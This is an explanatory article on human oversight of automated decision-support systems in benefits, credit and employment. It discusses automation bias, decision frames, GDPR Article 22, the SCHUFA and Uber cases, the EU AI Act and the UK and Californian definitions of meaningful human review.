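# Human oversight of automated decision support, and whether its decision logic can be understood

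## How software takes part in decisions about people

Human oversight of automated decision support means monitoring software that helps make decisions about people, judging its outputs and stepping in where needed. Benefits offices, banks, employers and hospitals use such software to prepare decisions about who gets a payment, a loan, a job interview or a treatment. A decision-support system gives a person a recommendation, score, summary or draft, and the person then decides. An automated decision is one that software makes without meaningful human involvement, a test that comes from European data protection law. Neither requires artificial intelligence. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), includes systems that only apply predefined rules.

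### Bots, rule engines and scores

Robotic process automation (RPA) is software that carries out clerical steps in other programs by following a fixed script. For example, it copies a figure from one screen, pastes it into a field on another and saves the entry. *Simplifying Compliance through Explainable Intelligent Automation* (Bowden, Cummins and colleagues, 2024) dates the term to 2012. In *Use of Advanced Automation in SNAP* (2025), the US Department of Agriculture (USDA), which oversees the food benefits that American states administer, reserves the term for bots that use "rule-based, non-discretionary logic" on structured inputs.

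Georgia's RenewalBOT, for example, prepares renewals of food benefits that need no interview. According to *Analysis of Robotic Process Automation in Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program* (Wroblewska, Kessler and colleagues, 2023), the bot copies the household's answers from the online renewal form into the state's eligibility system. It then looks the household up in other records, including child support, Social Security and a payroll database. It writes a case note and puts a red flag on any discrepancy, such as wages that appear in the payroll database but not on the form. The case then returns to the queue of a worker, who deals with the flags and makes the determination, because federal rules do not allow the bot to grant, refuse or change a benefit. Each case takes the bot 12 to 15 minutes, and during the study Georgia had licences to run 150 copies at once, day and night. If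 a case involves something outside the bot's script, such as a new household member, the bot stops, keeps what it has already entered and returns the case to a worker.

Renewals that went through Georgia's bot had a lower payment error rate than the state's cases overall. A bot cannot mistype, but this one was built for renewals without an interview, so easier cases may explain part of the gap. Wroblewska and colleagues warn that a programming error can affect many cases in a short time.

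Unlike a bot, which mainly moves data, a rule engine draws conclusions from it. Officials or programmers write conditions such as "if the household's income is above the limit, refuse", and the engine checks each one against the data in the case. The same data always give the same result. Some online forms contain simple versions. USDA (2024) includes, in its examples of automation without AI, forms that skip irrelevant questions or flag an answer that may affect eligibility.

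A risk score is an estimate based on past cases. Developers fit a statistical model to cases whose outcome they know, and the model gives more weight to features that tended to accompany that outcome, such as earlier debts or a recent change of address. For a new case, the model turns the same features into a number, and a cut-off turns the number into a category. In 2017 Durham Constabulary, a police force in north-east England, introduced a tool that sorted suspects into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending. Such a score can be right on average but wrong about a particular suspect, because it is based on the outcomes of other people with similar records.

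### Chatbots and agents

A chatbot is a program that answers in conversation. A scripted chatbot, which the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) calls rule-based in *Chatbots in consumer finance*, offers a menu or looks for keywords in what the customer types, then returns a reply that somebody wrote in advance. Anyone who has the script can list every answer the chatbot can give, but the chatbot can fail when a customer asks a question that nobody foresaw. The CFPB has collected complaints from people who got stuck in repetitive exchanges with bank chatbots. One person who disputed a debt was repeatedly told to log in to an account that did not exist.

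A chatbot built on a language model composes each answer afresh by predicting which words should come next, using patterns learned from very large amounts of text. Because it does not choose from a list of replies, it can answer unforeseen questions and summarise a file that no script covers. But the sentences it produces can be likely but false, and nobody can read all the possible answers beforehand.

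An agent also acts. *Agentic AI* (Darous, 2026), an article for the French data protection authority CNIL, describes the usual design, in which a language model receives a request, breaks it into steps and calls other programs to carry them out, taking account of each result before the next step. Some calls only fetch information, while others send an email, book an appointment or change a record. Darous distinguishes agents from chatbots by this second kind of call. Usage of the term is looser than this. Darous mentions an OECD report of February 2026 with around ten proposed definitions, and people commonly call even the simplest chatbot a "conversational agent".

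Bowden and colleagues note that a bank may combine a chatbot that talks with a customer about a stolen card with robotic process automation (RPA) that keeps the chatbot's answers accurate. In Georgia's call centres, voice and digital agents take down changes of address or household and then flag them for a worker, who makes any update that needs judgement.

### One claim, from form to signature

An invented example shows how a recommendation turns into a decision. A benefits office pays a monthly supplement to people who earn less than 1,500 a month. By law, earnings for a month are the pay for work done in that month. A kitchen assistant claims the supplement for May and states earnings of 1,200. Her employer pays her 1,100 every four weeks, and this year two paydays fall in May, on the 1st and the 29th.

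1. A bot copies her stated 1,200 into the case file. It then opens the tax authority's record for May and copies the figure it finds there, 2,200.
2. A rule compares the two figures. The record exceeds the claim by more than 100, so the rule marks a mismatch, and because the record also exceeds 1,500 it adds the note "over the limit".
3. A score estimates how likely a check is to uncover an overpayment. The office pays claims that score below 70 out of 100 without anyone looking at them, and passes the rest to a caseworker. This claim scores 78.
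4. A chatbot built on a language model drafts a summary of the file: the claimant under-reported her earnings by 1,000, the risk is high, and the office should refuse the payment for May.
5. A caseworker reads the summary, presses "approve" and signs the refusal. The payment system does the rest.

The claimant was entitled to the money. She earned about 1,200 for her 31 days of work in May, as she had stated, but May's record included pay for April's work because payday fell on the 1st.

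Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, insist on keeping prediction, recommendation, decision and execution apart. In the refused claim, the 78 is a prediction, the advice in the summary is a recommendation, the caseworker's signature is the decision, and the payment system executes it. Formally, the caseworker alone decides, but by the time the file reaches her, software has chosen which records count, found a mismatch, ranked the claim and written it all up. The EDPS points to intermediate steps like these when it warns deployers (the organisations that use a system, as distinct from the providers that supply it) not to assume that a human signature keeps a decision from being automated. If the caseworker approves a recommendation mainly because the system proposed it, the system has in effect made the decision.

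The same thing can happen across two organisations. SCHUFA, a German company, supplied banks with credit scores, and a bank employee formally decided on each loan. Barot (2024), in *Human supervision and decision-support systems*, another CNIL publication, recounts that the employees systematically relied on the score, so it in effect became the credit decision. In Durham, too, officers frequently followed the risk tool, although the choice between custody and rehabilitation remained theirs. This is weaker evidence that they deferred to the tool than it seems, since they would also often agree with a tool that was usually right. Their decisions in cases where the tool was wrong would be better evidence.

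Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's output without looking for evidence against it, or despite such evidence. Its opposite is aversion, the tendency to reject a system's suggestions on principle, even when they are correct.

### The decision frame

An alert caseworker might still refuse a claim because of assumptions built into the system before she saw the case. Such assumptions can shape her decision frame, which *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981) defines as the decision-maker's conception of the acts, outcomes and contingencies that belong to a choice. The frame depends partly on how the problem is formulated and partly on the person's own norms and habits.

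Tversky and Kahneman's best-known experiment asked students to choose between two programmes against a disease that was expected to kill 600 people. One group, of 152, read that the first programme would save 200 people, while the second offered a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72 percent chose the first programme. A second group, of 155, read about the same two programmes described in terms of deaths: under the first, 400 people would die, while the second offered a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. In this group, only 22 percent chose the first programme.

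Software fixes more than the description, so "decision frame" has a wider meaning here. It is what a system takes as given before it reaches a result: the options, the data, the quantity it estimates, the rule and threshold, and the way it shows the result. This is a working definition, not an established legal or technical term. Under it, the frame is part of the software rather than the caseworker's own thinking, and managers and programmers settled it before she opened the file.

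In the benefits office, the screen offers options to pay or refuse a claim, but not to pay now and ask the employer later. The software uses the claimant's stated earnings and tax record. It lacks the payslips and the pay interval, which would have cleared the matter up at once. It estimates the chance that a check will uncover an overpayment, which is different from the chance that the claimant was dishonest. A claimant who receives too little can never score highly on this measure.

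The rule treats whatever an employer paid out in May as earnings for May. Of its three thresholds, the law sets the limit of 1,500, and the office chose the tolerance of 100 and the cut-off of 70. The office could have chosen the cut-off to suit the number of caseworkers it employs. The display shows a high-risk label, an "approve" button and a summary that opens with "under-reported". A summary that opened with "the record for May contains two paydays" would have been just as true, and the caseworker would probably have read the file differently. The EDPS notes that even the colours on a screen can nudge an operator towards hasty acceptance.

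Two kinds of error follow from this, and they need different checks. If the employer had typed 2,200 instead of 1,200, that would be an error inside the frame, where the rule is sound but a figure is wrong. A caseworker would find it by comparing the file with the payslip. The kitchen assistant's case is an error of the frame. Every figure in her file is correct, the bot copied them accurately, and the rule worked as written. A reviewer who checks the file against the tax record will only confirm the refusal. To find the mistake, the reviewer has to ask whether the rule fits the law. The same mistake affects everyone on four-weekly pay whose paydays fall that way.

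When an office reuses a script from one programme in another, an accurately copied figure may mean something different in the new programme. Wroblewska and colleagues point out that American states calculate household income differently for Medicaid, the public health insurance, than for food benefits. A bot that correctly copied a Medicaid income figure into a food-benefit case could therefore still mislead the worker. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which compared tax data with the income that welfare recipients had reported, is the best-known case of data matching that went wrong on a large scale.

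The distinction between the two is not always clear. A bot that reads the wrong column in every file produces thousands of identical errors, much as a bad rule does, but repetition alone does not make them errors of the frame. The office never intended the bot to read that column, and a comparison with the source would expose the mistake.

### Where a person can stand

An office can place a person at several points in such a process, and what the person can see differs from point to point. In the most familiar arrangement, a reviewer checks the system's output and approves each case before it takes effect. The reviewer has the whole file and can override the system, that is, depart from what it proposed. During the pilot of RenewalBOT, Georgia's staff reviewed every case the bot had worked on. Reviewing every case is slow, so offices often use referral, passing selected cases to a person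 and letting the others through. Illinois uses a bot that completes a household's periodic report by itself if nothing has changed and creates a task for a worker if something has. In the invented office, the score determines which claims are referred, so a caseworker never sees a claim that scores 69.

A person can also watch the system while it runs and step in when something looks wrong. A supervisor in a benefits office, for example, might see refusals climb and halt the system. This works only if she has a sign that something is wrong, a way to stop the system and enough time to act.

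Reviewers can also examine samples or totals rather than every case. Georgia switched to reading a sample each day once its bot was in regular use. The EDPS accepts sampling where volumes are high, but notes that the decisions have already taken effect and that an error outside the sample may go unnoticed. Totals can reveal patterns that are hard to see in single files, such as refusals clustering among people on four-weekly pay. Tversky and Kahneman found something comparable with gambles. When 150 people faced two choices side by side, 73 percent ended up with a combination that was plainly inferior to another one on offer. When Tversky and Kahneman added up the amounts for a new group of 86, everyone chose the better combination. Classroom gambles are very different from benefit claims, but in both, some faults become visible only when someone adds the cases together.

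Finally, a person can review a decision when the person affected challenges it, which is called contestation. The kitchen assistant knows her own paydays, information which the system lacks, but she has to receive a refusal she can understand and have the energy to challenge it. In some processes this is the main chance for a human to notice a mistake. Texas runs a bot that matches death records against case files and, on a perfect match, automatically sends a notice of adverse action to a one-person household. USDA mentions no worker between the match and the notice, so somebody wrongly listed as dead would have to report the error. USDA asks states that want to use AI to summarize how they will audit the technology's individual actions when a claimant appeals.

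People disagree about which of these positions is sufficient, and there are four competing views. Some think a qualified person must be able to change each decision before it binds anyone. Others think institutions must first prove that a system is fit for its purpose, and may not rely on reviewers to make up for its defects. Advocates of interpretable models, in which a person can follow every step from data to result, argue that the decision logic itself must be readable. A fourth group would let reliable systems decide and give the people affected a strong right to contest the result. The disagreement is partly about values, but much of it is about facts: whether reviewers can tell wrong recommendations from right ones, whether explanations help them do so, whether readable rules have protected people in public offices, whether organisations give reviewers the time and authority to disagree,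 and whether anyone can supervise a chatbot that advises or decides.

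## The view that a qualified person must be able to change each decision

This view has more support in law than the other three. People who hold it accept that software may prepare a decision about a person, but they want someone with the right knowledge and authority to be able to change the result before it takes effect. European data protection law is based on this view. The EU's AI Act, a 2024 regulation that sets duties for organisations that supply or use artificial intelligence (AI), is largely based on it too.

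One argument for the view is that the data can leave out relevant facts. The ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026) is draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM) from the UK's data protection regulator. It warns that profiling, the automated evaluation of someone's traits or behaviour, can misjudge individuals even when it describes most people well, and the law concerns decisions about individuals. In the invented benefits office, the software had only the figures in the file, but a caseworker could have phoned the kitchen assistant to ask why the tax record showed 2,200.

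A human decision-maker can also owe an explanation to the person affected. Someone who has lost a benefit or a job wants to know why, and wants to give her own account to somebody who might change the decision in response. Software can produce a reason, but it has no duty to her, and she cannot blame it for being careless. On this view, explaining the decision and hearing her account are part of treating her fairly, even if the result stays the same.

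The remaining argument is about responsibility. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, says the European rule is meant to keep a human answerable for decisions that change people's lives. Crick (2026), in *Human rights in the loop*, takes a more exact version from the philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, who set two requirements for meaningful human control in 2018. A system must respond to the relevant human reasons, and its behaviour must be traceable to people who understand their role and can bear responsibility for the consequences.

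Evidence that reviewers seldom notice wrong recommendations would greatly weaken the argument from missing facts. The claimant could still put her case to an official, but that is worth little if the official only repeats what is on the screen.

### From the French law of 1978 to Article 22

The rule is much older than today's AI. Rijo traces it to France's data protection law of 6 January 1978, which barred courts from basing an assessment of someone's behaviour solely on automated processing. The law also restricted administrative and private decisions of this kind. In 1995 the EU turned the idea into a general right in Article 15 of Directive 95/46/EC.

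When the European Commission explained its draft of that directive in 1992, it argued that a computer's result looks objective and beyond dispute, so a human decision-maker may give it too much weight and abdicate responsibility. The Commission was describing automation bias, though it did not use the term. This risk is one reason defenders of the rule have never considered the mere presence of an official enough.

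The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 25 May 2018, carried the rule over as Article 22 and added explicit references to profiling. The article applies only if three conditions hold together:

- There is a decision about a person.
- The decision rests solely on automated processing.
- The decision has legal effects for the person, or affects the person in a similarly significant way.

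Refusing a social benefit or cancelling a contract has a legal effect. The GDPR's preamble gives two examples of decisions with similarly significant effects, the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without any human intervention. A video service also recommends films without human involvement, but the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) treats that choice as normally too minor to count as similarly significant.

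Most disputes are about the meaning of "solely". In its 2017 guidelines, the Article 29 Working Party, which brought together the EU's data protection authorities until 2018, said that a reviewer counts as human involvement only if they have the authority and competence to change the decision and consider all the relevant data. Someone who routinely applies a score without influencing the result does not count. Otherwise, a bank could avoid the rule by employing someone to press a key after each refusal. Human involvement is meant to add missing facts, allow the result to be explained to the person affected, and give someone real control over it, and a token reviewer can do none of these.

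Article 22 allows an organisation to make an automated decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain its own suitable safeguards. Organisations may use sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnicity, in these decisions only with explicit consent or on grounds of substantial public interest. Other articles require organisations to give people meaningful information about the logic involved.

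The Working Party also read Article 22 as a prohibition, although it is worded as a right. On this reading, an organisation can breach the article even if nobody complains, whereas a right might depend on somebody invoking it. The Court of Justice of the European Union later confirmed the Working Party's reading.

Article 22 gives organisations a reason to exaggerate the role of their staff, because its safeguards do not apply to a decision that a person has meaningfully reviewed. If a bank can show that its loan officers really decide, a rejected applicant has no right under the article to contest the decision, though other data protection rights remain. The applicant therefore depends heavily on the quality of the original review, and regulators have good reason to examine it closely.

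### The SCHUFA judgment

The SCHUFA case concerned a credit score calculated by one company and a lending decision issued by another. A bank in Germany refused a loan after receiving unfavourable information from SCHUFA. The applicant asked SCHUFA how it had arrived at the score. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method, but withheld the weighting of the factors as a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that the banks made the decisions.

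An administrative court in Wiesbaden referred the question to the Court of Justice, which ruled on case C-634/21 on 7 December 2023. The Court of Justice held that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision if the bank or other customer that receives it "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The Wiesbaden court had reported that a low score led banks to refuse a consumer loan in almost all cases.

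The judges wanted to close a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant would have to ask the bank for an explanation, but the bank did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. SCHUFA, which did know, would have owed the applicant nothing under Article 22. Rijo points out that the judgment made the article cover credit agencies as well as lenders.

The court thus looked at what determined the outcome in practice rather than at who signed the decision. It did not set a threshold for "strongly". A bank that refuses nearly everyone with a low score clearly meets the test. The answer is less obvious for a bank that also considers income, employment and an interview, and departs from the score in one case out of five.

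The court's test also does not distinguish bank staff who defer to the score from those who agree with it, the same difficulty as with Durham's police officers. The difference matters less to the applicant, because in both cases the score predicts the bank's answer and only the agency can explain the score. The test is therefore suitable for placing duties on the agency, but it is a poor measure of how well the bank's staff do their work.

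### The fine on Uber

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber 824,990,000 euros for decisions that it found no human had reviewed. The fine is the second-largest under the GDPR, after the 1.2 billion euros that Ireland imposed on Meta in 2023. The case began when a human rights organisation, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, took complaints from 171 French drivers to the French authority, CNIL. The Dutch authority handled the case because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands.

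Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software monitored drivers' behavior and passenger ratings. According to Sterling's Reuters report, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, the software treated certain behavior as a sign of fraud, such as taking unnecessary detours that raised the fare or accepting trips without intending to complete them. Drivers under suspicion temporarily lost access to their accounts. Low ratings also led to a temporary block and, if they persisted, to permanent removal, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Blocked drivers could not earn money through Uber.

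The Dutch authority judged that all these blocks were automated decisions with a significant effect. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) gives the reason as the "complete absence of human intervention in the decision-making process". The Dutch authority also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about the automated decisions, and says that Uber has since stopped both violations. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) quotes the authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, on the principle behind the fine: "These decisions should have been looked at first by a human being."

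Uber disputes the decision and has appealed. It told Reuters that its policies include human reviews and let drivers dispute a suspension. It said that fraud suspensions were usually brief and that it never permanently removed a driver for suspected fraud without human review. It also denied ever automating permanent removals for low ratings. It called the fine disproportionate, partly because it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021.

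These replies answer different accusations. On permanent removals, Uber and the authority disagree about whether somebody looked at the case beforehand, a factual question on which a court can examine the records. Uber's reported defence of the temporary fraud suspensions covers how long they lasted and what happened later, but includes no claim that a person approved each one in advance. The figure of 126 covers one year and one ground for removal, so it does not show how many drivers the fraud software suspended. The Dutch authority has not published that number either.

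The size of the fine reflects the size of the company more than the number of drivers. The GDPR caps such fines at 4 percent of worldwide annual turnover. PPC Land calculates that this one is about 1.85 percent of Uber's 2025 turnover of roughly 44.5 billion euros. Courts may still reduce or annul it. PPC Land cites a May 2026 analysis that found that close to 40 percent of the 7.1 billion euros in GDPR fines announced by then had been annulled or was under challenge.

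Even if the fine survives, it will not establish how much human involvement is enough. The authority did not have to decide that, because by its account nobody was involved. Its draft guidance from March 2025 does address the question, requiring assessors to have real authority to overrule the software and to use it when the case calls for it. Uber's offer to let drivers dispute a suspension does not satisfy the view behind Article 22, because a driver has already lost income by then. The offer also depends on drivers knowing their rights, and in a survey that the Dutch authority published in April 2026, nearly two in five Dutch residents did not know that they could ask for human intervention.

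In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as a list of conditions under which organisations may automate decisions. The proposal, part of a package of amendments to EU digital law called the Digital Omnibus, would also make clear that an organisation may rely on automation alone even where a human could have made the decision. That would weaken a common objection to the contract exception, that automation is not "necessary" if an employee could do the job. PPC Land notes that the analysis of Uber's conduct would have been different under such a text. However, the finding that Uber gave drivers too little information rests on another article.

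On 21 October 2026 the national governments agreed a common position on data protection, privacy and the reporting of cyber incidents. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) describes the position as a simplification of the rules. The existing Article 22 applies until the Council and the European Parliament adopt the same text to change it.

### What the AI Act asks of the reviewer

Article 22 determines when an organisation needs a meaningful reviewer, but it does not describe what the reviewer must do. The AI Act gives more detail for uses it classes as high-risk, which include assessing creditworthiness, selecting job applicants and evaluating eligibility for public benefits.

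Article 14 deals mainly with the provider, which must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Some of the necessary measures the provider builds in, and others it identifies for the deployer to put in place. How much oversight the Act demands depends on the risks, on the system's autonomy and on the context. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to do the following:

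- **Understand and monitor the system.** They need to know what it can and cannot do, so that they notice anomalies and unexpected results. In the benefits office, the caseworker would have to know that a high score is not a sign of dishonesty.
- **Remain aware of automation bias.** The Act uses this term, and it mentions in particular systems that give people information or recommendations for their decisions.
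- **Interpret the output correctly.** They should have whatever tools and methods of interpretation are available. A caseworker who takes a score of 78 as proof of an overpayment has misread it.
- **Disregard or reverse the output.** In any particular situation they must be able to decide not to use the system, or to override what it produced.
- **Intervene or stop the system.** A "stop" button or a similar procedure must bring it to a halt in a safe state.

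A reviewer can have all of these abilities without using any of them. The Act requires the provider to make it possible for a caseworker to remain alert to automation bias, and a warning on the screen might meet that requirement. Article 14 also does not generally require someone to check every case. It comes closest for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other bodily features, where two qualified people normally have to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. For a benefits score, an office could argue that a supervisor who watches the totals and can halt the system is enough. The demand that a person be able to change each decision before it takes effect therefore comes more from Article 22 than from the AI Act.

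Article 26 sets out the deployer's duties. A benefits office would have to follow the provider's instructions for use, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. To the extent that it controls the input data, it would also have to ensure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. An office that bases decisions on monthly earnings without recording how often people are paid might have difficulty meeting this data requirement.

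The deployer must also monitor the system in operation. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. It must keep any automatically generated logs it controls for at least six months, which allows somebody to reconstruct later what the reviewer saw. An employer must tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. Deployers must also tell people when a high-risk system makes, or helps to make, decisions about them. This duty is broader than Article 22, because it applies even where a human reviewer plays a real part.

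None of this binds the benefits office yet. The EU has postponed the high-risk rules for these uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For now, an office in the EU that wants to know whether its caseworkers do enough has to look to the GDPR.

### The British and Californian definitions

The UK has described meaningful review in more practical detail. The ICO's draft guidance of 31 March 2026 followed a change in British law, which Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes as a move from a general prohibition to a more permissive system built on safeguards. The new law still has to separate automated decisions from others, and it does so by asking whether there was meaningful human involvement. According to the draft, the person involved should:

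- assess and review the decision at a point where this can actually affect the outcome;
- have the ability to influence the outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision;
- have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
- take into account the relevant data and factors behind the decision.

The ICO adds that the list is not exhaustive and that reviewers should meet these criteria for every decision about a person. Occasional spot checks are not enough, because unchecked decisions have had no human involvement. The review must come before the organisation applies the decision. Designing the system does not count as human involvement, since it happens long before anyone knows whom the system will affect. Entering the data does not count either. The organisation should also record how the reviewer took part.

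The question arises even with simple technology. In one of the draft's examples, an automated clocking-in system flags an employee who has been late a certain number of times, and the human resources manager reviews the data and then decides to issue a warning. The ICO accepts this as meaningful involvement. In another example, a bank's software sets credit limits from customers' spending and repayment history, and an employee looks at a case only if the customer complains. The ICO finds no meaningful involvement here, because the employee becomes involved only after the decision.

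The draft is weak on simple rules. It does not count merely applying a rule that a human has already set as a decision by the system, and it gives the example of a shop that accepts some payment cards and rejects others. This makes sense for cards, but an office could describe "refuse if the record exceeds 1,500" in the same way, and that rule decided the kitchen assistant's claim, or at least led to its refusal. The ICO would probably answer that a benefits system evaluates personal information, and its guidance does list automatic assessments of benefit entitlement as automated decisions. However, its example of such an assessment relies on profiling, so it is unclear whether a plain income rule would count.

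The guidance is not final. The ICO's *Technology* page lists the consultation as closed and the final version as due in winter 2026. The Information Commission took over from the ICO on 30 September, according to the DCMS's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026). On 13 November, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on online advertising, still referred to the guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming. The final version will also inform a statutory code of practice.

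There is some evidence that British organisations need this requirement. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) mentions inconsistent implementation of meaningful human involvement. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision making mean for AI* reports that the ICO spoke with 30 employers and concluded that many who automate recruitment probably rely on solely automated decisions.

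The British parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights takes a similar position in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, published on 14 September 2026. Crick quotes the report as saying that the mere presence of a "human in the loop", meaning a reviewer inside an automated process, "is not enough to constitute meaningful human involvement or intervention". The committee wants the reviewer to be informed and independent enough to form an objective view, rather than one simply shaped by the system's output.

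This kind of independence is a stricter requirement than anything on the ICO's list. A caseworker who reads the summary "under-reported her earnings" before she opens the file may have full power to change the result, but the summary may still influence how she reads the evidence. To meet the committee's standard, an office might have to let her form her own opinion before it shows her the recommendation. Crick, a scientific adviser to the British government who writes in a personal capacity, adds a condition from engineering that the reviewer must also have permission and practical power to act on her judgement in the time available.

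The committee's report does not change the law. The committee asked for an AI Bill and a new regulator, but the government let the deadline for its response pass without making commitments, according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*.

California's privacy regulator finalised binding rules in July 2025 that define human involvement in automated decisions. The duties concerning automated decision-making technology apply from 1 January 2027. The rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, which means that a business uses the output to decide without human involvement. For human involvement to count, the reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

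Both definitions require the reviewer to have authority to change the decision and to consider information beyond the output. A Californian loan officer has to know what a score means and how to use it. A British one should also understand the system's logic, limitations and risks, and the organisation has to provide training in these. The British draft is also more explicit about timing and records. California's rules are already law, but they apply to businesses, so a state benefits office does not have to follow them.

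### The law and the caseworker

A legal definition is mainly a way of sorting decisions. Whether oversight does any good is a separate question, and *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, by Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024), tries to answer it by drawing on law, psychology, philosophy and computer science. Sterz and colleagues take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. They conclude that a person can oversee a system effectively only under four conditions:

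1. **Causal power.** The person can sufficiently influence the system and its effects.
2. **Epistemic access.** The person can learn what matters about the situation, including how the system works and what its output will lead to.
3. **Self-control.** The person is able to act on her own judgement, which exhaustion, for example, may prevent.
4. **Fitting intentions.** The person actually wants to do what the role is for.

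Sterz and colleagues argue that someone who has the power to change a decision, access to the relevant facts, and self-control is also morally responsible for what happens. On their account, effective oversight consists of moral responsibility and fitting intentions. An employer that keeps the relevant facts from a reviewer, or leaves her too exhausted to think, therefore makes her oversight ineffective and loses its grounds for blaming her.

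The refusal of the kitchen assistant's claim is clearly a decision, and it has a legal effect because it denies her a benefit. If her office is in the EU, whether Article 22 applies therefore depends on the caseworker's review. The caseworker saw the case in time and had the authority to pay the claim. But she read only the chatbot's summary before she pressed "approve", and under the Working Party's guidelines, a reviewer should consider all the relevant data. Her review would also fail the last of the ICO's criteria and California's requirement to analyse other relevant information. A regulator could reasonably treat the refusal as solely automated, despite the caseworker's signature.

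The office would then need one of the exceptions. It has no contract with the claimant that would make the decision necessary. Consent is doubtful, since someone who needs the money can hardly say no. The remaining exception is a law that authorises automated decisions on this benefit and contains suitable safeguards. Without such a law, the refusal would be unlawful even if the claimant had earned 2,200.

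No caseworker sees the claims that score below 70. The ICO's draft counts approving a benefit, as well as refusing one, as a decision with a legal effect. The office may not have considered this, because these claimants receive money. A claimant who receives less than she should has also been subject to an automated decision, and she may not find out.

Once its high-risk rules apply, the AI Act will cover only part of this process. The score evaluates people for a public benefit, and the chatbot's summary recommends a refusal, so both would probably count as high-risk AI. The Act's preamble excludes software that only carries out rules defined by people, such as the bot and the income rule. Unless a regulator treats the whole process as one system, Article 14 would require the office to equip the caseworker against errors in the score and the summary, but not against errors in the income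 rule, where the mistake occurred. Article 22 of the GDPR doesn't have this gap, because it applies to automated processing of any kind.

The four conditions of Sterz and colleagues identify the problem more precisely than the legal tests do. The caseworker had some causal power, since she could have paid the claim, but the screen limited her to two options. Her epistemic access was poor, because the file lacked the payslips and the summary described a difference between two figures as a false statement. The example doesn't include how tired she was or how many files were waiting. Her intentions are also unknown, since her signature would look the same whether she wanted to find out what the claimant was owed or only to clear her queue.

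A defender of this view would say that the office never tried real oversight. It could put the payslips in the file, add a button for questions to the employer, and teach its caseworkers that the law counts pay in the month the person did the work. A caseworker who knew this and had time for a telephone call would probably notice the two paydays. She could then pay the claim and explain to the kitchen assistant what had happened. Her override would correct that one decision but leave the rule unchanged for everyone else on four-weekly pay.

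## The view that institutions must prove a system fit before relying on reviewers

People who hold this view want an organisation to show that a system suits the decision before using it. If the benefits office had first tested its income rule on people with four-weekly pay, there would have been no wrong refusal for the caseworker to catch. They also want an organisation that means to rely on reviewers to show that those reviewers can catch the system's errors. Until it has done so, they do not count a reviewer as a safeguard.

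*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) gives the fullest statement of this view. Green surveyed 41 policy documents from around the world that require or recommend human oversight of public-sector algorithms. Twenty-three were laws or bills, eight were official guidance, and ten were manuals, policies and court rulings on disputed American risk scores in criminal justice and child welfare. Green uses "oversight" to mean a person's judgement at the moment a system produces a particular result.

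Twenty of the documents, including the GDPR, restrict decisions that software makes alone. Green thinks institutions can easily avoid this restriction by adding a nominal reviewer. The restriction also misses most of the systems that anger the public, since a person already makes the final decision in them. Another fourteen documents stress that officials keep their discretion to depart from the software's result. Green answers that people often use this discretion badly, accepting wrong recommendations and overriding right ones. American judges, for example, have frequently overridden recommendations to release defendants before trial.

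The other seven documents, including the Working Party's guidelines, require "meaningful" human involvement, but Green found no precise definition in any of them. The British and Californian definitions have since become more specific, but neither requires an organisation to show that its reviewers catch errors, which is the evidence Green wants.

Green also doubts human oversight more generally, because agencies often buy a system that predicts better than their staff and then ask the same staff to check its predictions. Judging a prediction can be harder than making one. The argument is strong for risk scores, where the caseworker has no better way of estimating the risk, but weaker for the income rule, since anyone with the payslips could have seen that the rule had gone wrong. Green accepts that better design might improve oversight, for instance by asking reviewers for a preliminary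 decision before they see the system's suggestion, but says how much it could improve is an open empirical question.

### How a reviewer can excuse a bad system

Green also argues that requiring oversight makes faulty systems look safe. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk of reoffending, when sentencing. The court had doubts about the score's accuracy, so it required a list of warnings and relied on the judges' discretion. It upheld the sentence of the defendant, Loomis, partly because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green sees a contradiction in this, because the score can't improve sentences without altering some of them, and there is no reason to use it if it may not alter any.

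Green slightly overstates the contradiction. A score could properly change the outcome of a few close cases without affecting the others, and Loomis's case may not have been close. But the court did use the judge's discretion to answer a question about the score's quality, and that discretion is not evidence of the score's accuracy. If an agency expects its staff to override a system often, Green advises it to improve the system or stop using it.

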